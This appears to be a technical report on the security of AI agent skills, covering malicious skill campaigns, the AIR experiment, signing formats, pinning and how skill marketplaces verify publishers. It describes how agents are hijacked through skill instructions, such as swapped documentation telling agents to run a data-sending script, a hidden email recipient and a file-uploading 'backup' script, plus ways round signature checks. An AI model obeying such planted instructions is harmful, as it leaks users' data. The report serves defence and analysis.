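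The second PyPI package, paperclip-ai, shows a limit of provenance records. The attacker published it from a GitHub workflow using trusted publishing. The repository contained harmless source code, but the workflow didn't build the package from that code. Instead, it downloaded a finished package that the attacker had uploaded by hand and sent that to PyPI. A record of the upload would have correctly named the repository and the workflow, but a reviewer who followed it to the source code would have read the harmless code instead of the code that was published.

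Taking the skills off the marketplace didn't delete them from users' computers. Zenity warned that people who had installed them had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### The AIR experiment

In June 2026 a security company called AIR showed that an attack can succeed without any change to the skill. The Hacker News' *Fake AI agent skill passed security* (2026) describes the experiment:

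1. AIR wrote a skill named brand-landingpage, which promised to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.
2. For setup instructions, the skill sent the agent to documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that domain. Google's own address is stitch.withgoogle.com. At this stage AIR's link led to Google's genuine documentation.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace that consists of a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are bookmarks that people often take as a sign of quality. The skill went in after a few days.
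4. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the documentation with a page that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR had a reason to make existing skill marketplaces look bad because it was about to launch its own. The argument would hold even if AIR had reached far fewer agents.

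For *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) read the skill's main file on GitHub, where it was still available in September. The file contained no malicious command, and the only thing wrong with it was the address it gave. It told the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", to install whatever was missing and to spare the user the technical details. Hoppe remarks that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

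The agent followed instructions that nobody had reviewed, but no byte in the skill's folder changed, so a signature on the folder would have stayed valid and a pinned digest would still have matched. A provenance attestation would have named the right repository and commit. Checking the publisher wouldn't have helped much either, since AIR is a real company and the skill was in the repository of a marketplace with a good reputation. If that marketplace signed its skills, the signature would have been made in good faith by people who had reviewed the file and found nothing wrong with it.

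A digest of the documentation page, stored in the signed skill, would have revealed the switch. But the check would also have failed whenever a genuine publisher fixed a typo on such a page, so few people would want to maintain one. It is simpler to copy the setup instructions into the skill's folder, where the signature covers them. A reviewer could also have caught the attack before it began by asking who owned stitch-design.ai.

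Legitimate skills can have the same weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills had outside links or dependencies that could control an agent's behaviour. Their example is a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill regularly checks the Moltbook website for a new version and overwrites its own SKILL.md with the download. They estimate that Moltbook's operator could have taken over the agents of 1.5 million users this way. A signature checked only at installation would cover the first version of that file but not later ones.

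The outside page may also change owners. In a second study, AIR looked for skills that relied on dead links. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* says that AIR found 925 such skills, registered the links, and gained control of roughly 134,000 agents with those skills installed. Sequoia has invested in AIR, which now offers a skill scanner, so these numbers should be treated with the same caution as the 26,000. But the method works, as the ctx attack on PyPI showed. The publishers of the 925 skills may have been honest, and their signatures would have been genuine.

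### Instructions, and packages from elsewhere

An agent carries out a skill's written instructions, whereas a computer doesn't carry out an ordinary package's manual, even if the manual is misleading. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 separate problems in the 157 malicious skills they confirmed, and 84.2% of the problems were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in program code.

One of those skills, for sending email, instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking the user for permission or mentioning it. The file contains no exploit for a virus scanner to recognise, and writing it is about as hard as writing a phishing email. A person who read the file would see the problem at once, but people install skills for the agent to read instead.

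Another was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations. The copy added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. If the copy had claimed to come from the original publisher, it would have failed the signature check. But the attacker could publish it under another name and sign it with another key. To notice the copying, a user would have to know which version was the original, and the skill format doesn't require a copy to record that.

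Skills can also draw on more marketplaces than packages can. A single skill may have the agent install one package from npm, another from PyPI and a third from Homebrew. A signature on the skill covers the line that names each package but not the package itself, which gets only the checks that its own installer performs. By default, neither npm nor pip checks signatures, so a loader could verify a skill and then let the agent install a package that nobody had verified.

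The Paperclip attacker used this route too. A companion skill that imitated one for the tool Browser Use contained instructions for agents to install the first of the two malicious PyPI packages. Relying on a second marketplace also had a disadvantage for the attacker, because people who monitor PyPI discovered that package long before anyone reported the skills. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks. If a skill names one of them, a reviewer who checks the package today will find nothing there.

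### Eight attacks and four defences

The table assumes that the loader checks each skill and blocks installation if the check fails. "Signature" means the publisher's own signature over every file in the folder. "Verified publisher" means that the marketplace has checked a domain or an identity and shows users the result. "Deters" means that the defence makes an attack harder or more conspicuous without preventing it.

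| Attack | Signature | Verified publisher | Provenance attestation | Pinning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new skill is malicious from the start | Misses | Deters | Misses | Misses |
| A look-alike or altered copy appears under another name | Misses | Deters | Misses | Misses |
| A publisher turns its own clean skill malicious | Misses | Deters | Misses | Stops, for existing users |
| A thief takes over a publisher's marketplace account | Stops, if the thief lacks the key | Misses | Stops, if the thief bypasses the usual workflow | Stops, for existing users |
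| Somebody alters the marketplace's copy | Stops | Misses | Stops | Stops, for existing users |
| Another skill with the same name replaces an installed one | Stops, if the loader remembers the key | Misses | Stops, if the loader remembers the repository | Stops |
| An outside page changes after review | Misses | Deters, if the publisher owns the page | Misses | Misses |
| A skill installs a malicious package from another marketplace | Misses | Deters, if the publisher knew | Misses | Stops later changes, if the skill pins the package too |

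Signatures work well against the attacks in the middle rows of the table, where an outsider interferes with an honest publisher's skill. Orca's researchers found that one marketplace was open to the replacement attack listed there, because it let a skill override another of the same name without alerting the user. A loader that stored the first publisher's key, as an Android phone does, would reject the replacement.

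Publisher verification is never rated higher than "deters". The Paperclip attacker owned getpaperclipp.com, so they would have passed a domain check. The marketplace would then have displayed the domain with its extra "p", and some users would have noticed. An identity check would have been harder to pass, but criminals who sign Windows malware pass such checks with stolen documents. Verification is rated "misses" for stolen accounts because the thief gets the badge along with the account.

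Most skills have no build step to record, so an attestation adds less for them than for a compiled program, which is why the provenance column may look harsh. An attestation still identifies the exact repository a malicious skill came from, and anyone who compared that repository with Paperclip's real one would have spotted the clone. For skills, an attestation is mainly useful for revealing an upload that didn't come through the publisher's normal route.

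Of the four, only pinning helps when a publisher starts attacking its users, and it protects only those who already have the clean version, until they accept an update. Orca found that the marketplace it studied updated skills in bulk, without pinning them or reviewing each one, so users lacked even that protection.

### Would the attackers have signed?

Requiring signatures would not have stopped any attacker willing to sign their skills. The ClawHub attackers registered their own accounts, and as far as anyone has reported, so did the publishers of Unit 42's five skills. The closest to direct proof that an attacker would sign comes from the Paperclip attacker, who set up trusted publishing for a malicious package even though an ordinary upload would have worked.

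The evidence from Liu, Chen and colleagues is weaker than it looks because they assume that the attacker is the publisher. A single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills in their study (54.1%) from one template, each imitating a different brand, and would surely have signed them all. But they didn't investigate whether any of the other 72 came from stolen accounts.

Attackers who are willing to sign may still be unable to sign under the name they want. If the marketplace checked company names, the maker of the 85 imitations could have signed as an unknown individual but not as 85 companies. A false identity at $300, the price in the earlier example of a banned scammer, would have cost only about $3.50 per skill. The attacker would have lost more later, when one ban removed all 85 skills at once.

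The dead links that AIR registered are the exception. The publishers in that case were probably honest, but signing would not have stopped an attack because the attacker would not have needed anyone's signature.

None of the main campaigns involved the kind of tampering that a signature reliably detects. One reason may be that publishing a skill has been so easy. An attacker who can open an account in minutes has little reason to steal one. If marketplaces made new accounts harder to get or slower to gain users' trust, established publishers would become better targets, as the maintainers of popular npm packages already are. An attacker who took over the account behind one of the most popular skills could reach a very large number of agents with a single update.

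## How an agent skill can be signed

A signature would help most against an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account but doesn't have the publisher's private key. But as of late October 2026, the Agent Skills specification had no field for a signature, a digest or a version number.

Publishers can still sign skills without a change to the specification, because a skill folder may contain extra files and the metadata field may contain extra entries. Some third-party proposals put verification information in these places, and others keep it outside the folder. In a draft led by the internet company Cloudflare, summarised in specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, a website lists its skills at a fixed address with a SHA-256 digest for each. As with any digest published beside a download, someone who breaks into the website can change both the skill and its digest.

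Another proposal, MOAT, has each registry keep a list of revoked skills. Installers compare digests across registries, so if one trusted registry revokes a skill, the user also learns about identical copies from elsewhere. This is useful because about half of all public SKILL.md files are exact copies, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one character.

### Turning a folder into one digest

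Signing works on a single digest, and a skill is a folder of files. The usual solution is to sign a list:

1. List every file by its path inside the folder, leaving out the signature file.
2. Compute the digest of each file.
3. Put the entries in a fixed order and write them in a fixed form.
4. Sign the list.

Suppose Example Tools publishes a skill called convert-document, containing SKILL.md and one script. The list might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

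```
SKILL.md             7c1e...
scripts/convert.py   b920...
```

The order has to be fixed because two computers may list the same files differently, which would change the digest of the list. Specifying "alphabetical" order isn't precise enough. SKILL.md comes before scripts/convert.py if capital letters sort before small ones, but after it if the sorting ignores case, because c precedes k.

Pico's *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One* gives an exact method from the company AgentLair. Each entry consists of the file's path, a zero byte, the file's digest and a line break. A path can't contain a zero byte, so a program can always tell where the path ends.

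The checker has to verify the signature on the list and recompute the digest of every file. Pico signed a real skill and then added one byte to its README. The signature was still valid because the signed data hadn't changed, and only comparing the digests revealed the edit.

Small differences between computers can cause false alarms. Git, the program most developers use to copy repositories, can convert line endings when it puts files on a Windows computer. The text looks the same, but its digest is different. A publisher can avoid this by configuring Git not to convert the skill's files.

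### NVIDIA's signed skills

The chip company NVIDIA uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, to sign the skills it publishes for its own software. The format was convenient because the foundation designed it for AI models, which, like skills, tend to consist of many files.

An OMS signature file has three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The innermost layer is a statement containing pairs of file paths and digests, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the guide to a program that makes and checks these signatures. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the statement and the signature. The outer layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a checker needs to verify the signature, such as a certificate.

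This bundle format doesn't require Sigstore's services. OpenSSF says signers can also use a company's own certificate authority, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. NVIDIA has its own root certificate.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check a skill's signature, which is in a file called skill.oms.sig at the top of the skill's folder. The user downloads the root certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills, installs a checking program and runs its `model_signing verify certificate` command. The command needs the locations of the skill's folder, the signature file and the root certificate, which is the trust anchor. An attacker who took over the repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together, and a new user's check would pass. The check would fail for someone using a certificate saved before the attack. NVIDIA could protect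 new users as well by publishing the certificate's digest somewhere else, or by having agent programs include the certificate.

Signing comes near the end of the release process. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the order, which is roughly:

1. A skill scanner called SkillSpector looks for malicious code and instructions.
2. Agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill. A skill that doesn't improve the results isn't ready for release.
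3. The publisher fixes serious findings from the scan, or records why it accepts them.
4. The publisher completes a skill card, which states the owner, licence, purpose and known risks.
5. The publisher signs the folder.
6. Users, or their automated builds, verify the signature before installation.

Signing a skill before review would be pointless, because fixing a problem changes the files and invalidates the signature. Signing after review also lets the signature indicate that the skill passed, provided that NVIDIA signs only skills that pass. Users have to trust NVIDIA to do this, because the signature covers only the bytes in the files and doesn't prove that they were reviewed.

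Even then, the scan leaves out the folders for evaluation tasks and build artifacts, although the signature covers the whole skill folder. A malicious file there would get a valid signature without being scanned. It would probably do nothing unless an instruction or script elsewhere in the skill led to it.

NVIDIA describes its signing of skills as a public experiment. The procedure doesn't depend on NVIDIA's hardware or on a particular agent, so another publisher could copy it with its own certificate.

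### What ignoring unsigned files permits

By default, the check fails if there is a file that isn't on the signed list. NVIDIA's documentation recommends this default for production releases, but the example commands in its blog post announcing the verified skills add the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`. With that option, the check still fails if someone has changed or deleted a signed file, but it accepts any number of new files.

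Adding a file can change what a signed script does without changing the script itself. Suppose convert.py contains the line `import json`, which normally loads Python's standard module for reading JSON data. Python looks for modules in the script's own folder before it looks in its standard library. An attacker who adds a file called scripts/json.py can therefore make convert.py run malicious code, and the relaxed check still passes.

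The option has innocent uses. A user might keep personal settings in the folder, and Python sometimes leaves cached files there after running a script. Storing those files elsewhere and keeping the check strict would be safer. People copy commands from blog posts, so NVIDIA should probably remove the option from its example.

### Signing with a Sigstore identity

haiku.skills, a Python library for loading skills into agents, uses Sigstore, so a publisher doesn't need to keep a private key. According to haiku.skills' *Signing and verification*, the author logs in with an existing account, and the program writes a file called SKILL.sigstore into the folder. A user of the library lists the identities to trust, each an email address or an automated workflow.

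A workflow's identity includes its branch, as in `sign.yml@refs/heads/main`, so a loader can be set to accept only skills signed from the main branch. This would help against an attack like the one on Red Hat's npm packages, in which the attacker published from a temporary branch.

The library's treatment of missing signatures is weaker:

| Trusted identities listed? | Signature | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
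| No | Any or none | Loads, marked unverified |
| Yes | Valid | Loads, marked verified |
| Yes | Missing | Loads, marked unverified |
| Yes | Invalid | Refuses to load |

An attacker who alters a signed skill is therefore better off deleting the signature too. The skill will then load, and the user is protected only if the agent program checks for the "unverified" mark and acts on it. A loader could prevent this by recording which skills were signed and refusing unsigned replacements.

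The library also leaves some files out of the digest, including hidden files, Python's cached files, the node_modules folder where JavaScript programs keep their dependencies, and anything excluded by a .gitignore file. Developers usually don't want such files in a release, but some contain code that runs. An attacker could alter a dependency in node_modules without invalidating the signature.

The .gitignore rule may allow more than its designers intended. A .gitignore file is hidden, so the signature doesn't cover it. If the library works as its documentation describes, an attacker could add scripts/json.py and a .gitignore file that names it, and the skill would still pass verification.

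haiku.skills provides a sample workflow that signs skills automatically when someone changes a SKILL.md file or a script on the main branch. The signature then shows that the skill was on that branch. It says nothing about a scan or review unless the project requires one before anyone can change the branch. The sample also doesn't run when somebody edits only a reference document, so the old signature would no longer match and the library would reject an honest update.

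Tools that use ordinary keys don't depend on a login account, but the publisher has to protect a private key. ClawHub's *Skillsign* describes a signing tool that people install as a skill. The tool stores private keys unencrypted in the user's home folder and has no trusted timestamps, and revoking a key takes effect only on the computer where it is done. File permissions keep other users of the computer from reading the key, but a malicious skill whose scripts run with the owner's privileges could still steal the key that the publisher uses to sign all its skills.

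### Packing a skill as a container image

Container images offer another way to sign a folder. An image consists of archives and a short manifest that lists their digests. The manifest's digest identifies the entire image, so Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, can sign just that digest.

redhat-et's *OCI Skill Registry* describes skillimage, a project from a Red Hat development group that packs skills as ordinary container images. Companies can store these in the registries they already run. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can also attach a skill directly to the container in which an agent works. In May 2026 the project listed signing and verification as planned. Chainguard has a similar registry for skills in beta.

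Red Hat could build much of the planned feature from existing tools. Red Hat's *Signing container images* explains how Podman, a program for running containers, can sign an image before upload, and how an administrator can set computers to reject unsigned images. An image's owner can move its tag, a readable label such as v1.2, to a different image, so a signer who relies on the tag may sign the wrong one. RHPDS's *Image Signing & Attestation*, a Red Hat training exercise, therefore has students give the signing tool Cosign the image's digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents.

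This approach suits a company that already runs its agents in containers. It fits a developer's laptop less well, because the agent there reads skills from an ordinary folder. A tool has to unpack the image into that folder, and the signature stays in the registry. If someone then edits the folder or copies it into another project, nothing in it shows that the skill was ever signed. By contrast, the skill.oms.sig and SKILL.sigstore files are copied along with the folder.

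### What gh skill records

In April 2026 GitHub launched gh skill, a command that installs skills from GitHub repositories. The command records which version the user installed but doesn't sign anything, and GitHub warns that it hasn't verified the skills.

Git already computes a digest for every folder in a repository from a list of each entry's name, type and digest. Example Tools signs much the same list. When gh skill installs a skill, it writes the repository, the version and the digest of the skill's folder into the header of SKILL.md. The update command compares the recorded digest with the one on GitHub, so it detects a change even if the publisher kept the old version number.

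A user can also pin a skill to a tag or commit so that updates skip it. A publisher can turn on immutable releases, which nobody can alter after publication, including an attacker who takes over the repository. This protects users who have pinned an existing release, but the attacker can still publish a malicious new release for everybody else.

GitHub puts the record inside SKILL.md so that it stays with the skill when somebody copies the folder. But anyone can edit the record. Someone who alters a copy of the skill can also leave the original repository's name and digest in the header. Going by GitHub's description, the update command would then find nothing new to install. The record is useful for tracking copies made in good faith, but it isn't evidence of who published a skill.

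Other installers keep the record in a separate file. Rosie, a skill installer from the makers of the Astro web framework, stores each skill's source, digest and installation date on one line of a lockfile, as Astro's *lockfile* shows. This leaves SKILL.md exactly as its publisher wrote it.

Digests are useful even without signatures. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, describe a check that the small firm Workloft built for the 60 skills, plugins and other packages on its main agent computer. The check runs each morning and takes about six seconds. In the firm's own test, it gave the right result in all ten cases, including an added line of instructions, a new script and a file of unchanged size with a faked date. Pinning should catch such changes, but it can't help with a skill that was malicious from the start. Because the firm checks only once a day,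 an agent could also use an altered skill for almost 24 hours before anyone finds out.

### One skill and five changes

Example Tools signs version 1.1 of convert-document in the OMS format. A user's loader then checks the skill in five situations:

| What happens | Strict check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits a line of SKILL.md | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds scripts/json.py | Fails | Passes |
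| An installer writes source details into SKILL.md | Fails | Fails |
| A marketplace serves version 1.0, which has its own valid signature | Passes | Passes |
| convert.py downloads a package when it runs | Passes | Passes |

If someone edits a line of SKILL.md, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the list. The check can't distinguish an attacker's edit from the user's own, and people often adapt skills for good reasons. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), mentions a skill for scientific writing that has more than a hundred forks, or separately developed copies. Duncan Brown adapted one of them for physics and documented his changes. The original author's signature would correctly fail on that version, and Brown would have to sign it under his own name.

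**The added file.** Only the strict check notices it.

A signature check can fail even when nobody has attacked the skill. For example, gh skill adds a note about the skill's source to the header of SKILL.md, which changes the signed file. The installer could verify the signature before adding the note, but every later check of the installed folder would fail. Exempting the header from the signature would be a poor solution, because it contains the description that the model uses to choose a skill. Rosie avoids the problem by writing the source details to a separate lockfile outside the folder.

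In a rollback attack, an attacker supplies an old signed version of a skill in place of the current one. The Update Framework defends against this with signed version numbers and expiry dates. The skill format has no standard place for either, and OpenSSF says that support for extra fields in the OMS list is still to come.

The signature doesn't cover the package that the script downloads. Example Tools could add a file to the skill's folder listing the package's exact version and digest, and have the script make pip reject anything that doesn't match. The skill's signature would then indirectly cover the package too. This is harder to do for a web page that the agent reads for instructions, as the AIR experiment showed.

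A loader should repeat the strict check before each use of the skill, not only at installation. The check takes a fraction of a second for a folder of a few text files.

### Designs that cover behaviour

An agent can't tell from a valid signature whether the convert-document skill should be reading passwords. Three research designs from 2026 add a statement of what a skill may do.

The first, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), presents SkillFortify, a program that checks, without running a skill, whether the skill can use more files, network access or other resources than it declares. SkillFortify assigns each skill one of four trust levels, which Bhardwaj adapted from SLSA. The lowest requires basic information about the skill's origin, and the highest requires a formal proof about its behaviour. The program also computes a trust score, which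 falls if the skill depends on less trusted components or if nobody maintains it.

SkillFortify writes its results into a lockfile. A sample entry in *Skill Lock JSON*, from the project's documentation, records a skill's digest, read access to files and the network, a trust score of 0.85 and the level "FORMALLY_VERIFIED". This read access could be enough to leak a file, because a program can put the file's contents into the web address it requests.

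The program doesn't yet sign or verify anything. Bhardwaj postponed signing to a second version, though the lockfile format can already hold signed statements. Until then, anyone who can edit the lockfile can raise a skill's score.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and its reported accuracy score (an F1 of 96.15%) implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. In real marketplaces, unlike this test set, nearly all skills are harmless. Zero false alarms in 270 harmless skills is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean some 10,000 false alarms in a marketplace of a million skills. Bhardwaj also reports that the analysis of how information flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

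The second design puts the check in the agent's own certificate. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, starts from the problem that an agent can gain a new tool while its credentials stay valid. Zhou's certificate includes a digest of everything the agent may use:

H = SHA-256(list of identifier, version, code digest and permissions for each skill or tool)

When the agent asks to use a password or other credential, the system takes these steps:

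1. It checks the certificate chain.
2. It computes H again from the agent's current skills and tools, and refuses access if the result differs from the certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate permits access to credentials this sensitive.
4. It checks for revocation.

If somebody added one line to convert.py, the agent would lose its access until a person or organisation authorised it again. This would solve the problem that users approve a skill rather than a particular version of it. But if an agent had 60 skills and each changed once a month, somebody would have to renew its authorisation about twice a day. For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only its public description, so the tool's maker could change the code without affecting H.

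Zhou tested a wider system that also records what agents do, using chains of 5 to 20 agents with real language models. The system detected all seven attack scenarios in the main test with no false alarms, and added less than 0.02% to the running time. Zhou chose the attacks, so the test shows that the system works as intended, but is weaker evidence of how it would perform against attackers who have studied it.

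In the third design, Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, uses a signed list of capabilities to decide when an agent must ask a human for permission. Metere argues that people who have to approve every action soon approve them all without reading. The agent should therefore ask less often about skills that somebody has checked. It never has to ask about a reversible action, such as a file change that it can undo. For irreversible ones, such as sending an email, the rule depends on the skill's level:

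| Level | What somebody has done | When the agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | Nothing beyond any signature | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Before irreversible actions that aren't on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests against simulated attacks | As for "declared", but the session stops if the skill's effects don't match the log of approved actions |
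| Formal | A program has proved that the skill can't go beyond its list | As for "tested" |

The paper is inconsistent about actions that aren't on the list. In one passage the agent program asks a human about them, and in another it refuses them outright.

A skill's signed data includes its level and a version number that can only go up, so a loader can reject an old version after seeing a newer one. Each signer also has a maximum level it can award. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score like SkillFortify's because an agent might argue its way to slightly more permission under a score, whereas a level requires a definite decision that people can audit and revoke.

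How useful the levels are depends on how precisely a skill has to describe what it does. The malicious email skill that Liu, Chen and colleagues found would have truthfully declared that it sends email. At the "declared" level, the agent could then have copied every message to the attacker without asking anyone, unless the signer had read the instructions and noticed the hidden recipient. Scripts are another gap, because the agent program can check the request to run convert.py but not necessarily what the script then does, which a sandbox would have to control.

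Metere has built the main parts into an open-source agent program called enclawed. The paper sketches how to test a skill with a group of attacking agents but reports no test results, so it's unclear how often a skill at the "tested" level would still misbehave.

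## What skill marketplaces verify about publishers now

All these designs require someone to decide which signers to trust, and most users will leave that to the marketplace. ClawHub has had the most reason to check its publishers, because attackers used new accounts to upload hundreds of malicious skills there in early 2026. It now scans each release before publication but still learns little about who the publisher is.

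### Publishing a skill on ClawHub

Suppose Example Tools wants to publish its convert-document skill on ClawHub. According to the November 2026 versions of OpenClaw's *Publishing* and OpenClaw's *CLI*, the process is:

1. A programmer signs in with a GitHub account. ClawHub's command-line program then saves an access token on the programmer's computer.
2. The programmer chooses an owner handle, the name under which the skill will appear. It can be a personal handle or one for an organisation, such as @example-tools.
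3. The programmer uploads the folder. ClawHub confirms that the token may publish for that handle, and checks the skill's name, version and files.
4. ClawHub holds the release back and scans those exact files. Nobody else can find or install the release in the meantime.
5. If the release passes, ClawHub publishes it. If the checks find malicious content, repeatedly fail or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't.

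ClawHub checks a publisher's identity only through the GitHub login. Any signed-in user can create an organisation handle under a name that isn't already taken, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, so the handle is no further evidence of identity. If a stranger registers @example-tools before the company of that name does, ClawHub will confirm only that each later release came from someone with access to the stranger's handle.

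Two ClawHub publishers can each have a skill called convert-document, so only the full name, such as @example-tools/convert-document, identifies a specific skill. Some of ClawHub's older functions still accept the short name alone. When a publisher deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves its short name for 30 days and then lets another publisher claim it, which carries the same risk as PyPI's reuse of deleted names.

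### What a pass means

In the scan, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G supply findings, and ClawHub's own ClawScan gives the verdict. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether a skill's name, summary, requested permissions and contents are consistent with each other. For example, a skill that publishes posts needs access to an account, so ClawScan doesn't treat that access as malicious in itself.

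The audit usually results in one of four labels: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw warns users that it isn't a guarantee. The label also has little to do with the publisher's identity, since a stranger's harmless copy of convert-document would deserve a pass as much as the original.

The command `openclaw skills verify` succeeds if the chosen version has a skill card, has a clean ClawScan result and isn't blocked as malware. It can succeed even if ClawHub doesn't know who the publisher is, but the output includes the publisher's handle, so this result is also easy to misread as confirming their identity.

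ClawHub is more careful about provenance. The same output names a source repository and commit only if ClawHub itself looked them up on GitHub when it published or imported the skill. Otherwise, the provenance field reads "unavailable". This is a good rule because a publisher who uploads a folder could claim it came from any repository.

After publication, users can report impersonation, and ClawHub checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the service. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, these checks can lead to an automatic warning and later an automatic ban.

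### Trusted publishing for plugins but not skills

ClawHub also distributes plugins, packages that add functions to the agent program itself. A plugin's publisher can set up trusted publishing much as on npm, though the first release has to be an ordinary upload.

In late November 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described this feature as "package-only for now". The workflow that publishes skills needs a ClawHub token, which the publisher stores as a secret on GitHub. Anyone who steals the token can upload a malicious version of a skill from their own computer. A malicious skill running with the programmer's privileges could also read the copy of the token that ClawHub's program keeps in a settings file.

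Plugins may have come first because they more obviously contain code, but a stolen skill account is at least as useful to an attacker, since a skill's scripts also run on the user's computer and its text directs the agent. OpenClaw still advises plugin publishers to keep a token available, partly because releases that start automatically when a programmer marks a new version need it. A leftover token probably made the second wave of the Ultralytics attack possible.

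### Official channels and reserved words

Only the OpenClaw organisation and its members can publish to the official channel of ClawHub's plugin catalogue. If Example Tools released a plugin for its own converter, ClawHub would list it as a community plugin, just as it would list an impostor's. OpenClaw says its program displays a warning before installing a plugin from outside the official channel. Because the warning appears for genuine companies' plugins as well as impostors', users will probably learn to ignore it.

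A publisher can also have an official badge. This is separate from the status of its plugins, so a publisher with a badge can have plugins that aren't official. ClawHub's administrators can mark an organisation as trusted, but organisations that users create for themselves aren't trusted by default.

ClawHub also stops publishers from giving themselves a status through topics, the short labels that help users browse skills. As of November 2026, it rejects 16 topics, including "verified", "official", "trusted", "audited" and "staff-pick". It standardises capitals and spaces before checking, so it also rejects "Staff Pick".

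The list seems to apply only to whole topics, so "security-verified" would probably be allowed. More importantly, it doesn't apply to the description, so a publisher who can't add the topic "verified" can still write "verified by security experts" there, though someone may report it as misleading.

### Twenty-three plugins under official names

Plugins on ClawHub can have two-part names like those on npm, such as @openclaw/whatsapp, where the first part is supposed to be the publisher's handle. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins whose names began with @openclaw or @clawhub but which belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the catalogue's 1,508 plugins had two-part names, so about 4% of those names falsely appeared official.

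All 23 plugins could run code. One was a wallet for ordinary money, and another, @openclaw/security-gate, was a tool for security reviews. Manifold read all of them and found nothing malicious. ClawHub's scanner marked six as suspicious and the other 17, including the security tool, as clean.

Many of the publishers may not have meant to deceive anyone. HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes* lists 15 accounts that published the plugins, 13 of which had only one each. A name like @openclaw/zulip could have meant "the plugin that connects OpenClaw to Zulip", a chat program. But users might have installed these plugins because of their names, and any of the 15 accounts could later have sent those users a malicious update.

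ClawHub already had a rule that should have prevented this. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Publishing*, the server checks that a user may publish under the chosen owner before it creates a release. But a release's owner and its package name are separate pieces of data, and ClawHub hadn't consistently required them to match. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* adds that the protection of official names didn't cover every package already published, so some of the 23 plugins may have predated the check.

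Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. By 19 June ClawHub had removed all 23 plugins from its listings and added a procedure for disputed names. ClawHub now rejects an upload if the first part of the plugin's name doesn't match the publisher's handle, and a plugin with a two-part name can be transferred only to the publisher its name identifies.

Only someone with access to the @openclaw handle can now publish under it. But this doesn't help Example Tools if a stranger already has @example-tools, because the stranger's handle and plugin names will match.

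The company would have to use the new procedure, which OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes. It fills in a public form on GitHub and gives evidence that anyone may see, such as:

- the history of its GitHub organisation
- official documentation that uses the name
- proof that it controls the domain or an email address there
- control of the same name on npm, PyPI or another registry
- a trademark

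Claimants must not post passwords, contracts or identity documents, but can ask for a private channel to share sensitive evidence. Staff can transfer the name, reserve it, rename or hide the disputed plugin or skill, ask for more proof, or refuse the claim. They also consider how people already use the name, so a company with a matching trademark won't automatically get it.

Having a person compare several kinds of evidence will probably lead to better decisions than automatically checking one kind. But Example Tools first has to notice the impostor, and until staff decide, the impostor may keep the name and any users it attracts.

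### When the publisher is a git address

Many loaders accept the address of any git repository. When a user installs a skill this way, only the company hosting the source code has checked the publisher. For a skill on GitHub, the user gets an account name. GitHub lets an organisation prove that it controls a domain and shows this on its profile page, but the files a loader downloads don't include this information. The author's name on each change is even weaker evidence, because Git accepts any name and email address. GitHub's own gh skill command records the repository but doesn't check who controls it.

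skills.sh works this way too. It identifies a skill by its GitHub account and repository, and publishers don't have to apply for a listing. The attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills therefore needed only a GitHub organisation with a plausible name. On Tessl, another skill registry, the name of a publisher's workspace comes before the name of the skill. This keeps two publishers' skills apart but doesn't show which company owns a workspace.

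BeClaude, a small independent directory, makes better use of GitHub's account names. It keeps a list of recognised companies and open-source projects, and attributes a skill to one of them only if the source repository is under that organisation's GitHub account. If Paperclip were on the list, its clone would not be labelled as Paperclip's. But somebody has to maintain the list by hand, so it helps well-known publishers more than new ones.

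### The directories of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's directory lists Claude plugins, which are bundles that can include skills. According to Anthropic, a developer submits a GitHub repository and connects a GitHub account. Anthropic then checks with GitHub whether that account can push changes to the repository. It checks again when the developer publishes the plugin or turns on automatic publishing.

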